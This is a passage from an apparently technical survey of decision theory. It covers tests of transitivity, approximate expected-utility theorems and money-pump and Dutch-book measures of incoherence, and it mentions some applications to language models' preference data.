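The majority choice between two options depends on whether the median difference between their utility draws is above zero. Unlike mean differences, median differences can form a cycle. If the differences are normally distributed, their medians equal their means, so the majority choices follow the order of the mean utilities.

Thurstone denied that he was assuming normality, because he defined his scale as the one on which each option's fluctuations are normal. But he pointed out that this definition can be tested. If a spacing of the scale makes one option's fluctuations normal, the same spacing should work for the others. No spacing could make the fluctuations of all of Rubinstein and Segal's options normal while keeping the draws independent, because stretching or compressing the scale leaves the order of any two draws unchanged, and the majority cycle would remain.

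### What a Thurstonian fit takes for granted

In Thurstone's model, an agent chooses A over B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher mean utility. Its predicted majority choices are therefore transitive for any means and variances, whatever data the model is fitted to. So a transitive ranking of fitted utilities is not evidence that the agent's preferences are transitive.

Single answers can still form cycles, because the model draws new utilities for each question. With means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, asking about each pair once produces a cycle about 23 percent of the time. Under the moderate condition, this figure can't exceed 25 percent. Rubinstein and Segal proved that the maximum for mixtures of rankings is one-third, which three rotating rankings reach. Even the adviser's choices would therefore look transitive in two out of three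 trials. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that observing few cycles doesn't prove that someone has transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

The evidence for transitivity has to come from how well the model's predictions match the actual choices, and only a mismatch can count against transitivity. The rotating rankings must produce a mismatch, because whatever order the fitted model puts A, B and C in, it will get at least one of the three majority choices wrong.

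The free variances can make the mismatch look smaller. If a researcher fits Thurstone's model to the rotating rankings by maximum likelihood, the fit keeps improving as one option's variance grows. Choices involving that option become coin flips in the model, while the remaining pair gets exactly the right probability of 2/3. The researcher would see one very noisy option rather than a cycle, so a large fitted variance can be a sign of intransitivity.

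The choice of fit measure also matters. The documentation for the Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, a function for the statistics program R, includes an example in which the model fits 100 random rankings of five items almost perfectly. Random rankings give choice probabilities close to one half, which the model matches by giving every item about the same mean. Fit accuracy avoids this problem because it stays near 50 percent for random answers.

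Counting cycles isn't a reliable way to measure how far preferences are from being transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except in one pair. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cyclic triad, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, because every number in between completes a cycle. In both cases, reversing that one choice would make the preferences transitive.

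### Separating noise from intransitive preferences

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) defined a preference as a majority choice and tested the weak condition with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighboring gambles differed so little in probability that Tversky expected some people to choose the larger payoff. He expected the same people to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart, which would complete a cycle.

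From 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky selected eight who showed signs of this pattern in a first session and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Six of them violated the weak condition, all in the predicted direction. One chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 gamble 70 percent of the time and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 gamble 60 percent of the time, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 gamble 85 percent of the time.

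Tversky argued that inconsistency alone couldn't explain such violations. One problem with this conclusion is statistical. He rejected the weak condition for five of the eight students, but used a test whose standard distribution is wrong for conditions of this kind. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found only one significant violation.

The other problem is that the weak condition can fail for someone who always follows a transitive ranking, like the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend testing the triangle condition instead. The choices of Tversky's student violate that condition too, since 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But with 20 answers per pair, the excess of 0.15 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17, so these three pairs alone don't rule out a mixture of rankings.

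Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 data sets in which researchers had pooled choices from many people. Only 12 fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows, and only four did so significantly, which is about what chance would produce. This undermines many reports of intransitivity, but it isn't strong evidence that individuals have transitive preferences, because a mixture fits a group well if the group's members have different rankings.

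The triangle condition can also miss intransitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but answers wrongly a third of the time. It then has the same choice probabilities as the adviser and passes the test. It fails only if its error rate is below a third. Conversely, an agent with one transitive ranking can fail the test if it makes more errors on some pairs than on others. With error rates of 5 percent on A and B, 5 percent on B and C, and 30 percent on A and C, the sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.70 = 1.20, which is above the limit of 1. Because the weak condition and the triangle condition rule out different things, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested language models against both in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*.

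Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the mixture approach, which assumes a new ranking for every choice, with one in which a person has fixed preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes answers wrongly. Under the second approach, researchers can estimate the error rate by asking each question twice within a block. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 18 percent of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10 percent. Researchers can then look at whole patterns of answers within a block. The adviser, who keeps the same ranking all day, would never produce a cycle within one day. There are no such blocks when a language model is asked each question in a separate prompt.

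Researchers have continued to disagree about how to interpret experiments on people. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that resemble Rubinstein and Segal's example, where each option is more likely than not to beat the next in a cycle. They found that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on noise. Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences combined with errors could also explain these choices.

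In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) try to resolve the dispute with response times. In their model, an agent chooses x over y when V(x,y) + ε is positive, where V(x,y) is the strength of the preference and ε is random noise that can differ from pair to pair. V doesn't have to be a difference between two utilities, so the underlying preferences can form a cycle. The method relies on the well-established finding that people make easier choices faster, so a fast answer indicates that V(x,y) + ε was far from zero.

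Majority choice can be misleading when the noise is skewed. Suppose V(x,y) + ε is −1 in 60 percent of choices and +5 in the other 40 percent. The agent usually chooses y, but the average is +1.4, so if the noise averages zero, the underlying preference is for x. Response times would reveal this, because the choices of x would be faster. The method therefore infers a preference for x only if, for every time limit, the agent chose x at least as often as y within that limit. Signals above any given strength then favor x at least as often as y, so the average of V(x,y) + ε can't be negative, whatever the shape of the noise.

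Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this method to two existing data sets on choices between lotteries. When it revealed a preference for every pair in a possible cycle, the preferences were truly intransitive 19 percent of the time in one data set and 14 percent in the other. The most common cycles involved a series of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance in return for a much larger prize. This is the reverse of the pattern Tversky had predicted.

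This is stronger evidence than a violation of the weak condition, because it doesn't depend on symmetric noise. But it requires response times that reflect the strength of a preference. A language model that has to answer with a single letter does about the same computation for every pair, so its response times contain no comparable information.

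## Approximate versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The vNM theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms exactly. An approximate version would show that if an agent nearly satisfies the axioms, it ranks lotteries approximately by expected utility. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) proves two theorems of this kind. Both relax the requirement on how an agent treats mixtures of lotteries, but still require completeness and transitivity to hold exactly.

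### The relaxed axioms and their theorems

Chambers and Echenique measure every lottery against the best and worst outcomes. The utility u(p) of a lottery p is the probability x for which the agent is indifferent between p and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability x and the worst otherwise. For the traveller choosing among three cities, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 and Amsterdam, the worst outcome, has a utility of 0. Without this fixed scale, one could make two utility functions look close by compressing both.

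For an expected-utility maximizer, the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam is worth exactly 0.375 to the traveller. The relaxed axiom, ε-reduction of compound lotteries, allows an error smaller than ε. For any lotteries p and q and any mixing probability λ,

|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − [λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q)]| < ε.

If ε is 0.02, the coin flip can be worth anything between 0.355 and 0.395.

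The other assumptions are exact. Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. No lottery is better than the best single outcome or worse than the worst one, and moving probability from the worst outcome to the best is always an improvement.

Let ℓ(p) be the expected utility of p, calculated from the utilities of its outcomes. The theorem states that, for a lottery with k possible outcomes,

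|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε.

The proof is by induction on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the bound is the axiom itself. A lottery over three outcomes is a mixture of one outcome and a lottery over the other two. The mixing adds an error of less than ε, and the error from the two-outcome lottery does not grow, because averaging multiplies it by a probability. Each further outcome adds at most another ε.

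Conversely, if the agent's utility function is within ε of an expected-utility function everywhere, and the two agree on single outcomes, then the agent satisfies the relaxed axiom with 4ε in place of ε.

The other theorem assumes epsilon-independence, which is closer to the original axiom. Suppose p and q are equally good. Under exact independence, getting p with probability α and a third lottery r otherwise is as good as getting q with probability α and r otherwise. Under epsilon-independence, q may need a slightly different probability α′ to make the two equally good, but α′ must be within ε of α. Chambers and Echenique show that u and ℓ then differ by less than n²ε, where n is the total number of outcomes.

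The proof replaces each outcome in a lottery with an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes. Each replacement can shift every probability in the lottery by up to ε. After n replacements, each of the n probabilities may be off by up to nε, so the total error may be up to n²ε. Whether this theorem has a converse is an open question.

### The Allais example

Chambers and Echenique illustrate the idea with a version of the Allais paradox, the best-known violation of independence. It uses four lotteries, each of which pays nothing if the prize isn't won:

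- A: an 80 percent chance of $4,000
- B: $3,000 for certain
- C: a 20 percent chance of $4,000
- D: a 25 percent chance of $3,000.

When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people these choices in Israeli pounds, 82 percent preferred B to A and 83 percent preferred C to D. C and D are A and B with a 75 percent chance of nothing mixed into each, so anyone who made both choices violated independence.

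Cumulative prospect theory, a rival to expected utility, can explain the pattern. It distorts probabilities before using them as weights. In the version that Chambers and Echenique use, a chance p of winning x dollars has the value g(p)·x^0.54, where

g(p) = p^0.74 / [p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74]^(1/0.74).

This gives A a value of 61.7 and B a value of 75.4, so B is preferred to A. C is narrowly preferred to D, with values of 22.1 and 22.0. If the mixing probability in D, which is its chance of $3,000, rises from 0.25 to 0.27, D's value becomes 23.1. D is then preferred to C, which removes the conflict with the preference for B over A.

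As Chambers and Echenique point out, this repairs only the choices among these four lotteries, not the person's preferences in general. Epsilon-independence concerns equally good lotteries, and for those the same formula requires a larger change. Under the formula, $3,000 for certain is exactly as good as a 93.7 percent chance of $4,000. Mixing in a 75 percent chance of nothing reduces that 93.7 percent chance to 23.4 percent. The formula makes a 23.4 percent chance of $4,000 as good as a 29.6 percent chance of $3,000, whereas exact independence would require 25 percent. These preferences therefore satisfy epsilon-independence only if ε is larger than about 0.046. A researcher who estimated ε from the smallest change that reverses a paradoxical choice would underestimate it.

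### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose two utility functions, u and v, never differ by more than δ. Someone who chooses the option x with the highest v, when x* has the highest u, gets

u(x) ≥ v(x) − δ ≥ v(x*) − δ ≥ u(x*) − 2δ.

The outer steps hold because u and v differ by at most δ, and the middle step holds because x maximizes v. The loss is therefore at most 2δ. It equals 2δ when v rates x and x* equally, while u rates x lower than v does by δ and x* higher by δ.

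The argument also works with u and v swapped. If an agent maximizes a utility function u that is within δ of an expected-utility function, its choice always has an expected utility within 2δ of the best available. When two lotteries differ by more than 2δ in expected utility, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

If δ is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.04 on the scale that Chambers and Echenique use. A loss of 0.04 is as bad as replacing a 4 percent chance of the best outcome with a 4 percent chance of the worst.

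### How useful the bounds are

With ε at 0.02, the theorem for relaxed reduction guarantees that the utility of every two-outcome lottery is within 0.02 of its expected utility. Most experiments use lotteries with few outcomes, so the bound is informative for them. But for a lottery over all 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, the bound is 499 × 0.02, or about 10, which is uninformative because both utilities lie between 0 and 1. The bound for epsilon-independence is 5,000 for the same lottery.

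Most of this growth comes from the proofs, which add outcomes one at a time. We can instead split the 500 outcomes into two halves, split each half again, and continue until only single outcomes are left, which takes nine rounds. Each round adds an error of at most ε, because the errors within the two halves are averaged rather than added. With ε = 0.02, the total error is at most 9 × 0.02 = 0.18.

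Mathematicians have studied this problem as part of a theorem by Donald Hyers and Stanislaw Ulam on nearly convex functions. *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants* (Dilworth, Howard and Roberts, 2018) gives the exact constant, which grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes and is 8.98 for 500 outcomes.

The quadratic bound can be reduced to a logarithmic one in the same way. Given a mixture of two lotteries, we can use epsilon-independence twice to replace each lottery with an equally good mixture of best and worst. Each replacement shifts the mixing probability by less than ε, so the utility of the whole mixture shifts by less than 2ε. Epsilon-independence therefore implies relaxed reduction with error 2ε, and the logarithmic bound applies with 2ε in place of ε.

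| Outcomes in the lottery | Relaxed reduction, published bound | Relaxed reduction, logarithmic bound | Epsilon-independence, published bound | Epsilon-independence, logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 9.98 | 0.18 | 5,000 | 0.36 |

Some growth is unavoidable, as Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (1999) show in *On the Size of Approximately Convex Sets in Normed Spaces* using entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a lottery is. To adapt their example to preferences, suppose that 498 of the 500 outcomes have a utility of 0.5, and that an agent likes being uncertain about which of them it will get. For each bit of this uncertainty, the agent adds 0.02 to a lottery's value, weighted by the chance of getting one of the 498.

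Mixing two lotteries adds at most one bit to their average uncertainty, so the agent's value for the mixture differs from the weighted average of its values for the two lotteries by at most 0.02. But an equal chance of all 498 outcomes has 8.96 bits of uncertainty, and the agent values it at 0.68 instead of 0.5. An experimenter who tested only two-way mixtures of simple lotteries could miss this error of 0.18.

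Violations can also be too large for any fixed ε. Chambers and Echenique prove similar theorems for delayed rewards and for choices with unknown probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown, some agents consider a range of estimates and judge each option by the estimate least favorable to it. Doubling all the payoffs doubles the size of these agents' violations, so the violations have no upper limit, and the theorem doesn't provide a nearby expected-utility function.

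### Noisy choosers

Both theorems assume a complete and transitive order, so neither covers an agent that chooses x over y in 70 percent of queries. Replacing the percentages with majority choices helps only if those choices contain no cycles. If they contain even one cyclic triad, no function u represents them, so there is no u for ℓ to approximate.

A researcher could apply the theorems to the fitted means of a Thurstonian model, which always form a complete and transitive order. This would show how close the fitted model is to expected utility, but not how close the agent is to the fitted model. Fit accuracy measures the latter as a share of pairs, not as a distance in utility.

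Some approximate results cover random choice. In *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, Nascimento (2022) proves that decision-making is nearly rational if and only if it offers almost no opportunities for arbitrage, and applies the result to choice probabilities. This approach starts from possible losses rather than the vNM axioms.

### From few cycles to a ranking

We can also relax transitivity on its own. Suppose a researcher has majority choices for every pair of n options, without ties, and finds T cyclic triads. How many of these choices would the researcher have to reverse to get a ranking?

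Each pair belongs to n − 2 triads, so reversing one choice removes at most n − 2 cycles, and at least T/(n − 2) reversals are needed. The upper limit comes from ranking the options by how many others each one beats, from most to fewest. The option in place k has w_k wins. A pair is reversed if the lower option beats the higher one, and B_k is the number of reversed pairs with one option in the top k places and the other below them.

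If every choice matched the order, the top k options would have k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 wins between them. Each reversed pair counted in B_k takes away one. Also, every triad that isn't cyclic contains exactly one option that beats both others, so T equals the total number of triads minus the sum of w_k(w_k − 1)/2. Together, these two facts give

2T = Σ B_k(1 + w_k − w_{k+1}),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. Wins never increase as we go down the order, so every bracket is at least 1, and the B_k add up to at most 2T. A reversed pair whose options are r places apart is counted in r of the B_k. The distances between the options in all the reversed pairs therefore add up to at most 2T.

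So reversals between distant options use up more of this total, and the number of close pairs is limited because, for any r, fewer than n pairs are r places apart. The number of reversed pairs is therefore at most 2√(nT).

This is a removal lemma, which says that a structure with few copies of a forbidden pattern needs only a few changes to have none. The limit on changes can still be a large share of all pairs when only a small share of triads are cyclic. If 1 percent of the triads among 500 options are cyclic, T is about 207,000 and the limit is about 20,350 reversals, or 16 percent of all pairs.

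The true number can be fairly close to that limit. Suppose an agent sorts 500 options into five groups of 100, always chooses the option from the better group, and decides each pair within a group by a single coin flip whose result it keeps. About a quarter of the triads within groups are cyclic, or just under 1 percent of all triads. Any ranking fixed before the coin flips would get about half of the pairs within groups wrong, or 9.9 percent of all pairs. A ranking chosen to match the flips would do somewhat better. An agent can therefore have a cycle rate of about 1 percent with no underlying order within any of the five groups.

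For GPT-4o's cycle rate of about 2.5 percent, the limits are 0.8 and 26 percent of pairs. High fit accuracy also shows that choices are near a ranking, and here it gives a much tighter upper limit. The Thurstonian fit missed 8 percent of held-out pairs, so some ranking disagrees with only about 8 percent of the majority choices.

A related measure counts individual answers instead of majority choices. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) describes the swaps index, which Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester introduced in 2015. For a given ranking, the index counts how many available options rank above the one the agent chose. The agent's score is the lowest weighted total that any ranking gives. With two options at a time, the score is the share of answers that go against the best-fitting ranking. Since 9.7 percent of GPT-4o's answers went against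 its own majority choices, no ranking could bring its score below 9.7 percent.

None of these counts measures how much a reversal matters. The person whose only mistake is preferring 0 to 101 makes just one reversal, but it loses as much utility as any reversal could. Ranking nearly all pairs correctly therefore doesn't imply the closeness in utility that the 2δ bound needs.

### Utility maximization up to a threshold

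A different approach keeps the utility function but lets the agent ignore small differences in utility. The agent prefers x to y only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a threshold θ, sometimes called a just-noticeable difference. Suppose someone wants the lightest of three parcels, which weigh 100, 104 and 108 grams, but doesn't notice differences of less than five grams. This person is indifferent between the first two parcels and between the last two, but prefers the first to the last. Indifference is therefore not transitive, although strict preference still is.

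When two options differ in expected utility by less than the threshold θ, the agent may choose either one, and its choices can then form cycles. The agent loses at most θ in any one choice between two options, so it still approximately maximizes expected utility.

Unless something fixes the scale of utility, though, the model rules out no choices, because giving every option the same utility puts all differences below any threshold. Money can fix the scale. If the academic with three contracts would pay $20 for each swap in the cycle, a utility function measured in dollars can fit those choices only if θ is at least $20.

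A Thurstonian agent has no fixed threshold above which it always chooses correctly, because normal noise occasionally makes it choose the worse option however large the gap in utility. But its average loss is bounded. Suppose the mean utilities of two options differ by m, and the difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of s. The agent chooses the option with the lower mean with probability Φ(−m/s), so it loses m·Φ(−m/s) on average. If m is 0.5 and s is 1, the agent makes the wrong choice 31 percent of the time and loses 0.15 on average. The average loss is largest, at about 0.17s, when m is about three-quarters of s, because mistakes are smaller when the gap is smaller and rarer when it is larger.

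This guarantee assumes that the means are the agent's real values and the fluctuations are errors. It also measures loss in Thurstonian rather than vNM units, so the average loss can be small even when violations of independence are large.

### Distance to expected utility in data

Economists often study choices from budgets, where a person divides money between assets that pay off in different states of the world. They typically measure consistency with an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. Suppose someone spends $100 on bundle X when bundle Y would have cost $90, and later, at different prices, spends $100 on Y when X would have cost $95. Each purchase suggests that the person prefers the bundle they bought, so the purchases conflict. Afriat's index is the largest share of the budget at which such conflicts disappear. Here it is 0.95, because the conflict disappears if we ignore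 savings of 5 percent or less. As Echenique and colleagues note, Paweł Dziewulski has since derived the index from a model of just-noticeable differences.

Echenique and colleagues argue that Afriat's index is the wrong measure of distance to expected utility. It tests whether choices fit some utility function over bundles, and many such functions aren't expected utilities. It also repairs inconsistent choices by shrinking budgets, but expected utility restricts the rate at which a person trades money in one state for money in another. For a risk-averse person, that rate has to match the price ratio, which the size of the budget doesn't affect.

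A single purchase can violate expected utility without lowering Afriat's index. For example, an asset that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads costs $1, and one that pays $1 on tails costs $2. Someone spends $100 to receive $10 on heads and $45 on tails. Swapping the two amounts would give the same lottery, an even chance of $10 or $45, for $65. An expected-utility maximizer who wants more money would not pass up that saving. Afriat's index is still a perfect 1, because it measures only conflicts between purchases and there is only one purchase here.

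The alternative is to find how far a person's beliefs would have to depart from the true probabilities for expected utility to explain the choices. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in an earlier draft of the same paper, define the distance e as follows. Each purchase k may have its own beliefs μᵏ, but for any two states s and t, the believed odds must stay within a factor of 1 + e of the true odds:

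1/(1 + e) ≤ (μᵏ_s/μᵏ_t) / (μ*_s/μ*_t) ≤ 1 + e,

where μ* gives the true probabilities. The distance is the smallest e for which a single concave utility function for money then explains every purchase. It would be the same if the errors were in the prices or in the utilities instead of the beliefs.

In the coin example, e is 1. A risk-averse person would pay twice the price for the larger payoff on tails only if they thought tails was at least twice as likely as heads.

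Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to three experiments, each with more than 1,000 participants. Many participants had an Afriat index close to 1, but their choices were far from expected utility. The distance was smaller for people who bought less of an asset when its price was higher, as expected utility with risk aversion requires. It was also smaller for younger people, people with higher cognitive ability and employed people.

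Unlike the theorems of Chambers and Echenique, this measure doesn't need a transitive order. Beliefs can change from one purchase to the next, and with a large enough e they can explain any set of purchases, including contradictory ones. But the purchase that needs the largest adjustment determines e, so one careless choice can make a mostly consistent person look far from expected utility. The measure also requires monetary payoffs, prices and an assumption of risk aversion. Pairwise choices between outcomes described in text have no prices, so calculating e for a language model would require giving it budgets to spend.

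## Approximate versions of the money-pump argument

The exact money-pump argument considers only whether some series of trades would take the agent's money. An approximate version would link the amount lost to how far the agent is from maximizing a utility function. Economists have proved such a link for buyers choosing goods at given prices, and a similar result holds for people who bet on their stated probabilities.

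### The total money pump

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, begin with a buyer and two goods, say apples and bananas. On Monday an apple costs $1 and a banana costs $2, and the buyer takes one apple and two bananas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes two apples and one banana. The buyer pays $5 for each basket, but each would have cost only $4 on the other day.

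An arbitrageur who knows the buyer's plans can profit from this. She starts with Monday's basket in stock, sells it to the buyer for $5 and buys Tuesday's basket in the market for $4. On Tuesday she sells that basket for $5 and buys Monday's basket back for $4. She ends with her original stock and $2 more.

More generally, suppose the buyer takes bundle x_t at prices p_t in round t, so that p_t · x_t is the amount spent. The arbitrageur sells x_t and buys x_σ(t), where σ is some reordering of the rounds. The total money pump is her profit from the best reordering:

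TMP = max over σ of Σ p_t · (x_t − x_σ(t)).

The buyer pays only the market price, so the arbitrageur doesn't make them any poorer. The $2 is what the buyer could have saved by getting the same two baskets in the opposite order. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, describes the profit in a way closer to the dean's trades with the academic. On Monday the buyer paid $5 for one basket when the other cost $4, so they would apparently pay at least $1 to upgrade from the cheaper basket. On Tuesday they would pay at least $1 to switch back. Someone who sold them both upgrades would leave them with their original basket and $2 less.

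Lanier and colleagues compare this profit with two measures of how far the buyer is from maximizing utility. For each measure, they allow any utility function U and use the one that gives the smallest distance.

- Wasted utility, Q, treats U as the value of a bundle in money, so the buyer should choose the bundle with the largest U(x) − p_t · x. The waste in each round is the difference between that maximum and what the buyer actually achieved. Q is the total over all rounds.
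- Wasted spending, A, is the amount the buyer spent minus the smallest amount that would have bought the same total utility.

The theorem is that TMP = Q = A. The most an arbitrageur can extract equals the smallest total departure from utility maximization, whether we measure that departure in utility or in spending.

In the fruit example, one of the best utility functions values every basket at the lower of its Monday and Tuesday costs. Both of the buyer's baskets are then worth $4. The buyer pays $5 for each, a net value of −$1, when the other basket would have given a net value of zero. No basket has a net value above zero, because none costs less than it is worth. The wasted utility is therefore $2. The wasted spending is also $2, since the buyer spent $10 on baskets worth $8 in total, and $8 would have been enough.

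### Why the three quantities are equal

To prove one direction, we fix any utility function and any reordering. In each round, the best available bundle is at least as good for the buyer as the one the arbitrageur buys. When we add up the rounds, the utilities of the bundles cancel, because the buyer and the arbitrageur buy the same bundles in a different order. Only the difference in cost remains, so the wasted utility is at least as large as the arbitrageur's profit. The wasted spending is also at least as large as this profit, because the arbitrageur's order gives the same total utility for less money.

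For the other direction, suppose the arbitrageur has found the best reordering. Nobody can pump money from her purchases, because if a further reordering saved money, hers would not be the best. By an older, exact theorem, if nobody can pump money from a set of purchases, some utility function of the kind used in Q makes them all optimal. Under that function, the arbitrageur wastes nothing, and the buyer wastes exactly the difference between their spending and hers, which is the total money pump. So neither Q nor A can be larger than TMP.

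This is the closest result to an epsilon money-pump theorem. If nobody can extract more than $2 from a buyer, the buyer is within $2 of maximizing some utility function, and the reverse is also true. This relationship is exact for any number of goods and purchases, whereas the bounds for the relaxed vNM axioms grow with the number of outcomes.

The money-pump argument also covers buyers whose purchases are partly random. Lanier and colleagues prove that an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs can earn as much per round, in the long run, as one who foresees every purchase. Suppose the price of a good is $1 or $2 with equal probability, and a buyer takes one unit or three, also with equal probability, whatever the price. The buyer spends $3 per round on average. An arbitrageur who buys three units whenever the price is $1 and one unit whenever it is $2 can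 supply the same quantities for an average of $2.50, so noise alone costs the buyer 50 cents per round.

The same theory can also explain the mistakes. The fruit purchases would have been optimal if the buyer had mixed up the two days' price lists. If a buyer always responds optimally to outdated prices that follow the same distribution as the true ones, the utility function that implies the least waste approaches the buyer's real one as purchases accumulate.

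### Pumping money from a consistent buyer

A positive total money pump doesn't always mean that a buyer's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose someone has $1 on the day before payday and spends it on one bag of rice. The next day they have $4 and buy two bags at $2 each. A utility function that increases with the amount of rice explains both purchases, since the buyer got as much rice as they could afford each time. But an arbitrageur could buy two bags on the first day and one on the second for $4, and sell all three to the buyer for the $5 they spent.

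The pump exists because Q and A assume that a dollar is worth the same in every round, while this buyer needs it more before payday. Lanier and colleagues therefore also define a constrained money pump, in which the arbitrageur is not allowed to lose money in any round. On the first day of the rice example, the arbitrageur would receive $1 and spend $2, so the constraint rules out her plan and the constrained pump is zero. In the fruit example she gains $1 on each day, so the constrained pump is still $2.

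The constrained pump is zero exactly when some utility function explains every purchase, given what the buyer spent each time. When it is positive, it equals both the constrained version of wasted utility and the constrained version of wasted spending. The constrained version of wasted utility compares the buyer's bundle only with bundles that cost no more.

### The money pump index and food purchases

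Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured money pumps in real shopping data. They looked for cycles of purchases in which the buyer could each time have afforded the next bundle in the cycle, and at least once would have saved money by buying it. Such a cycle violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which holds exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains the purchases. The money pump index of a cycle is the arbitrageur's profit divided by the buyer's total spending in it. For the fruit buyer, the index is $2 out of $10, or 20 percent.

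The data came from supermarket checkout scanners in a Midwestern US city and covered 494 households over two years, from 1991 to 1993. The researchers grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. They checked every cycle of two, three or four periods and found that 396 households violated GARP at least once. For a typical household the index was only about 6 percent, or $12.80 out of an average monthly food bill of $213. That figure is for a typical violating cycle, not the household's total loss over the two years.

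Some violations may not be real, because the researchers had shelf prices but couldn't see every coupon a household might have used. They tested whether price errors as large as typical coupon discounts could explain the violations, and at the 5 percent significance level they couldn't rule out this explanation for any of them. The test is lenient by design, but even when the researchers cut the assumed errors to a fifth of their size, it ruled out the explanation for only about 5 percent of the violations.

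Echenique, Lee and Shum also simulated households that divided the same budgets among products at random. On average, three or four of the 494 violated GARP, about a hundredth as many as among the real households. A likely reason is that money spread at random over hundreds of products ends up in small and fairly equal shares, and someone who always spends fixed shares of a budget maximizes a utility function. The absence of money pumps is therefore weak evidence that a buyer has well-considered preferences.

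The money pump index can differ greatly from Afriat's index, which measures how much we have to shrink budgets before the conflicts disappear. In one example, Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a cycle of three purchases costing 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. At the prices of each 10-cent purchase, the next bundle in the cycle would also have cost 10 cents, but at the prices of the $1 purchase, it would have cost only 1 cent. Shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, breaks the cycle at the two small purchases, so Afriat's index is a perfect 1. But an arbitrageur could make 99 cents from the $1.20 spent, so the money pump index is 82.5 percent. In the food data, Afriat's index implied typical waste of 2 to 3 percent, less than half the money pump index.

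### Computing the index

A household usually has many violating cycles, so the researchers summarized them by their mean or median. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles, so they considered only cycles of up to four periods. In a comment on the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that computing the exact mean or median is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for all large data sets. They proposed instead using the largest and smallest index of any cycle, which a computer can find quickly. The two can differ widely, averaging 9.4 and 3.4 percent in the food data.

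Kader's method estimates the mean by sampling. It puts a household's purchases in a random order and makes a cycle from every run of two or more consecutive purchases. The order 1, 2, 3 gives the cycles 1–2, 2–3 and 1–2–3, and the method then adds any missing pairs, here 1–3. For 26 purchases, each ordering gives 625 cycles. Kader gives longer cycles more weight because each ordering includes every pair but only a few of the longer cycles. The weighted average over the violating cycles approaches the true mean as the number of orderings grows.

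Kader illustrates this with three purchases whose violating cycles have indices of 25, 12.5 and 20 percent. Using all six orderings gives the exact mean, 19.2 percent. For the food data, the sampled estimate averages 6.07 percent across households. The average for cycles of up to four periods is 6.10 percent, so leaving out the longer cycles made almost no difference. The method would need an impractical number of orderings if a buyer's violations appeared only in very long cycles.

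The total money pump is easier to compute than the mean index, which requires an average over every possible cycle. Finding the single best plan for an arbitrageur is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

### Dutch books and degrees of incoherence

A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs. It is a set of bets, each fair according to the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its probabilities are incoherent, meaning they violate the laws of probability.

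Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes someone called Joshua, who gives a coin a probability of 0.2 of landing heads and 0.2 of landing tails. Joshua therefore considers 20 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and for the same bet on tails. If he sells both, he receives 40 cents and pays out $1, so he is certain to lose 60 cents.

Doubling the bets would double the loss, so the amount has to be divided by the total stakes. Joshua loses 60 cents on stakes of $2, or 0.3 per dollar. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, writes the general measure as

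L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σ b_i(1_i(ω) − p_i), with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1,

where p_i is the stated probability of event i, b_i is the stake on it, and 1_i(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. This too is a linear program, and L(p) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

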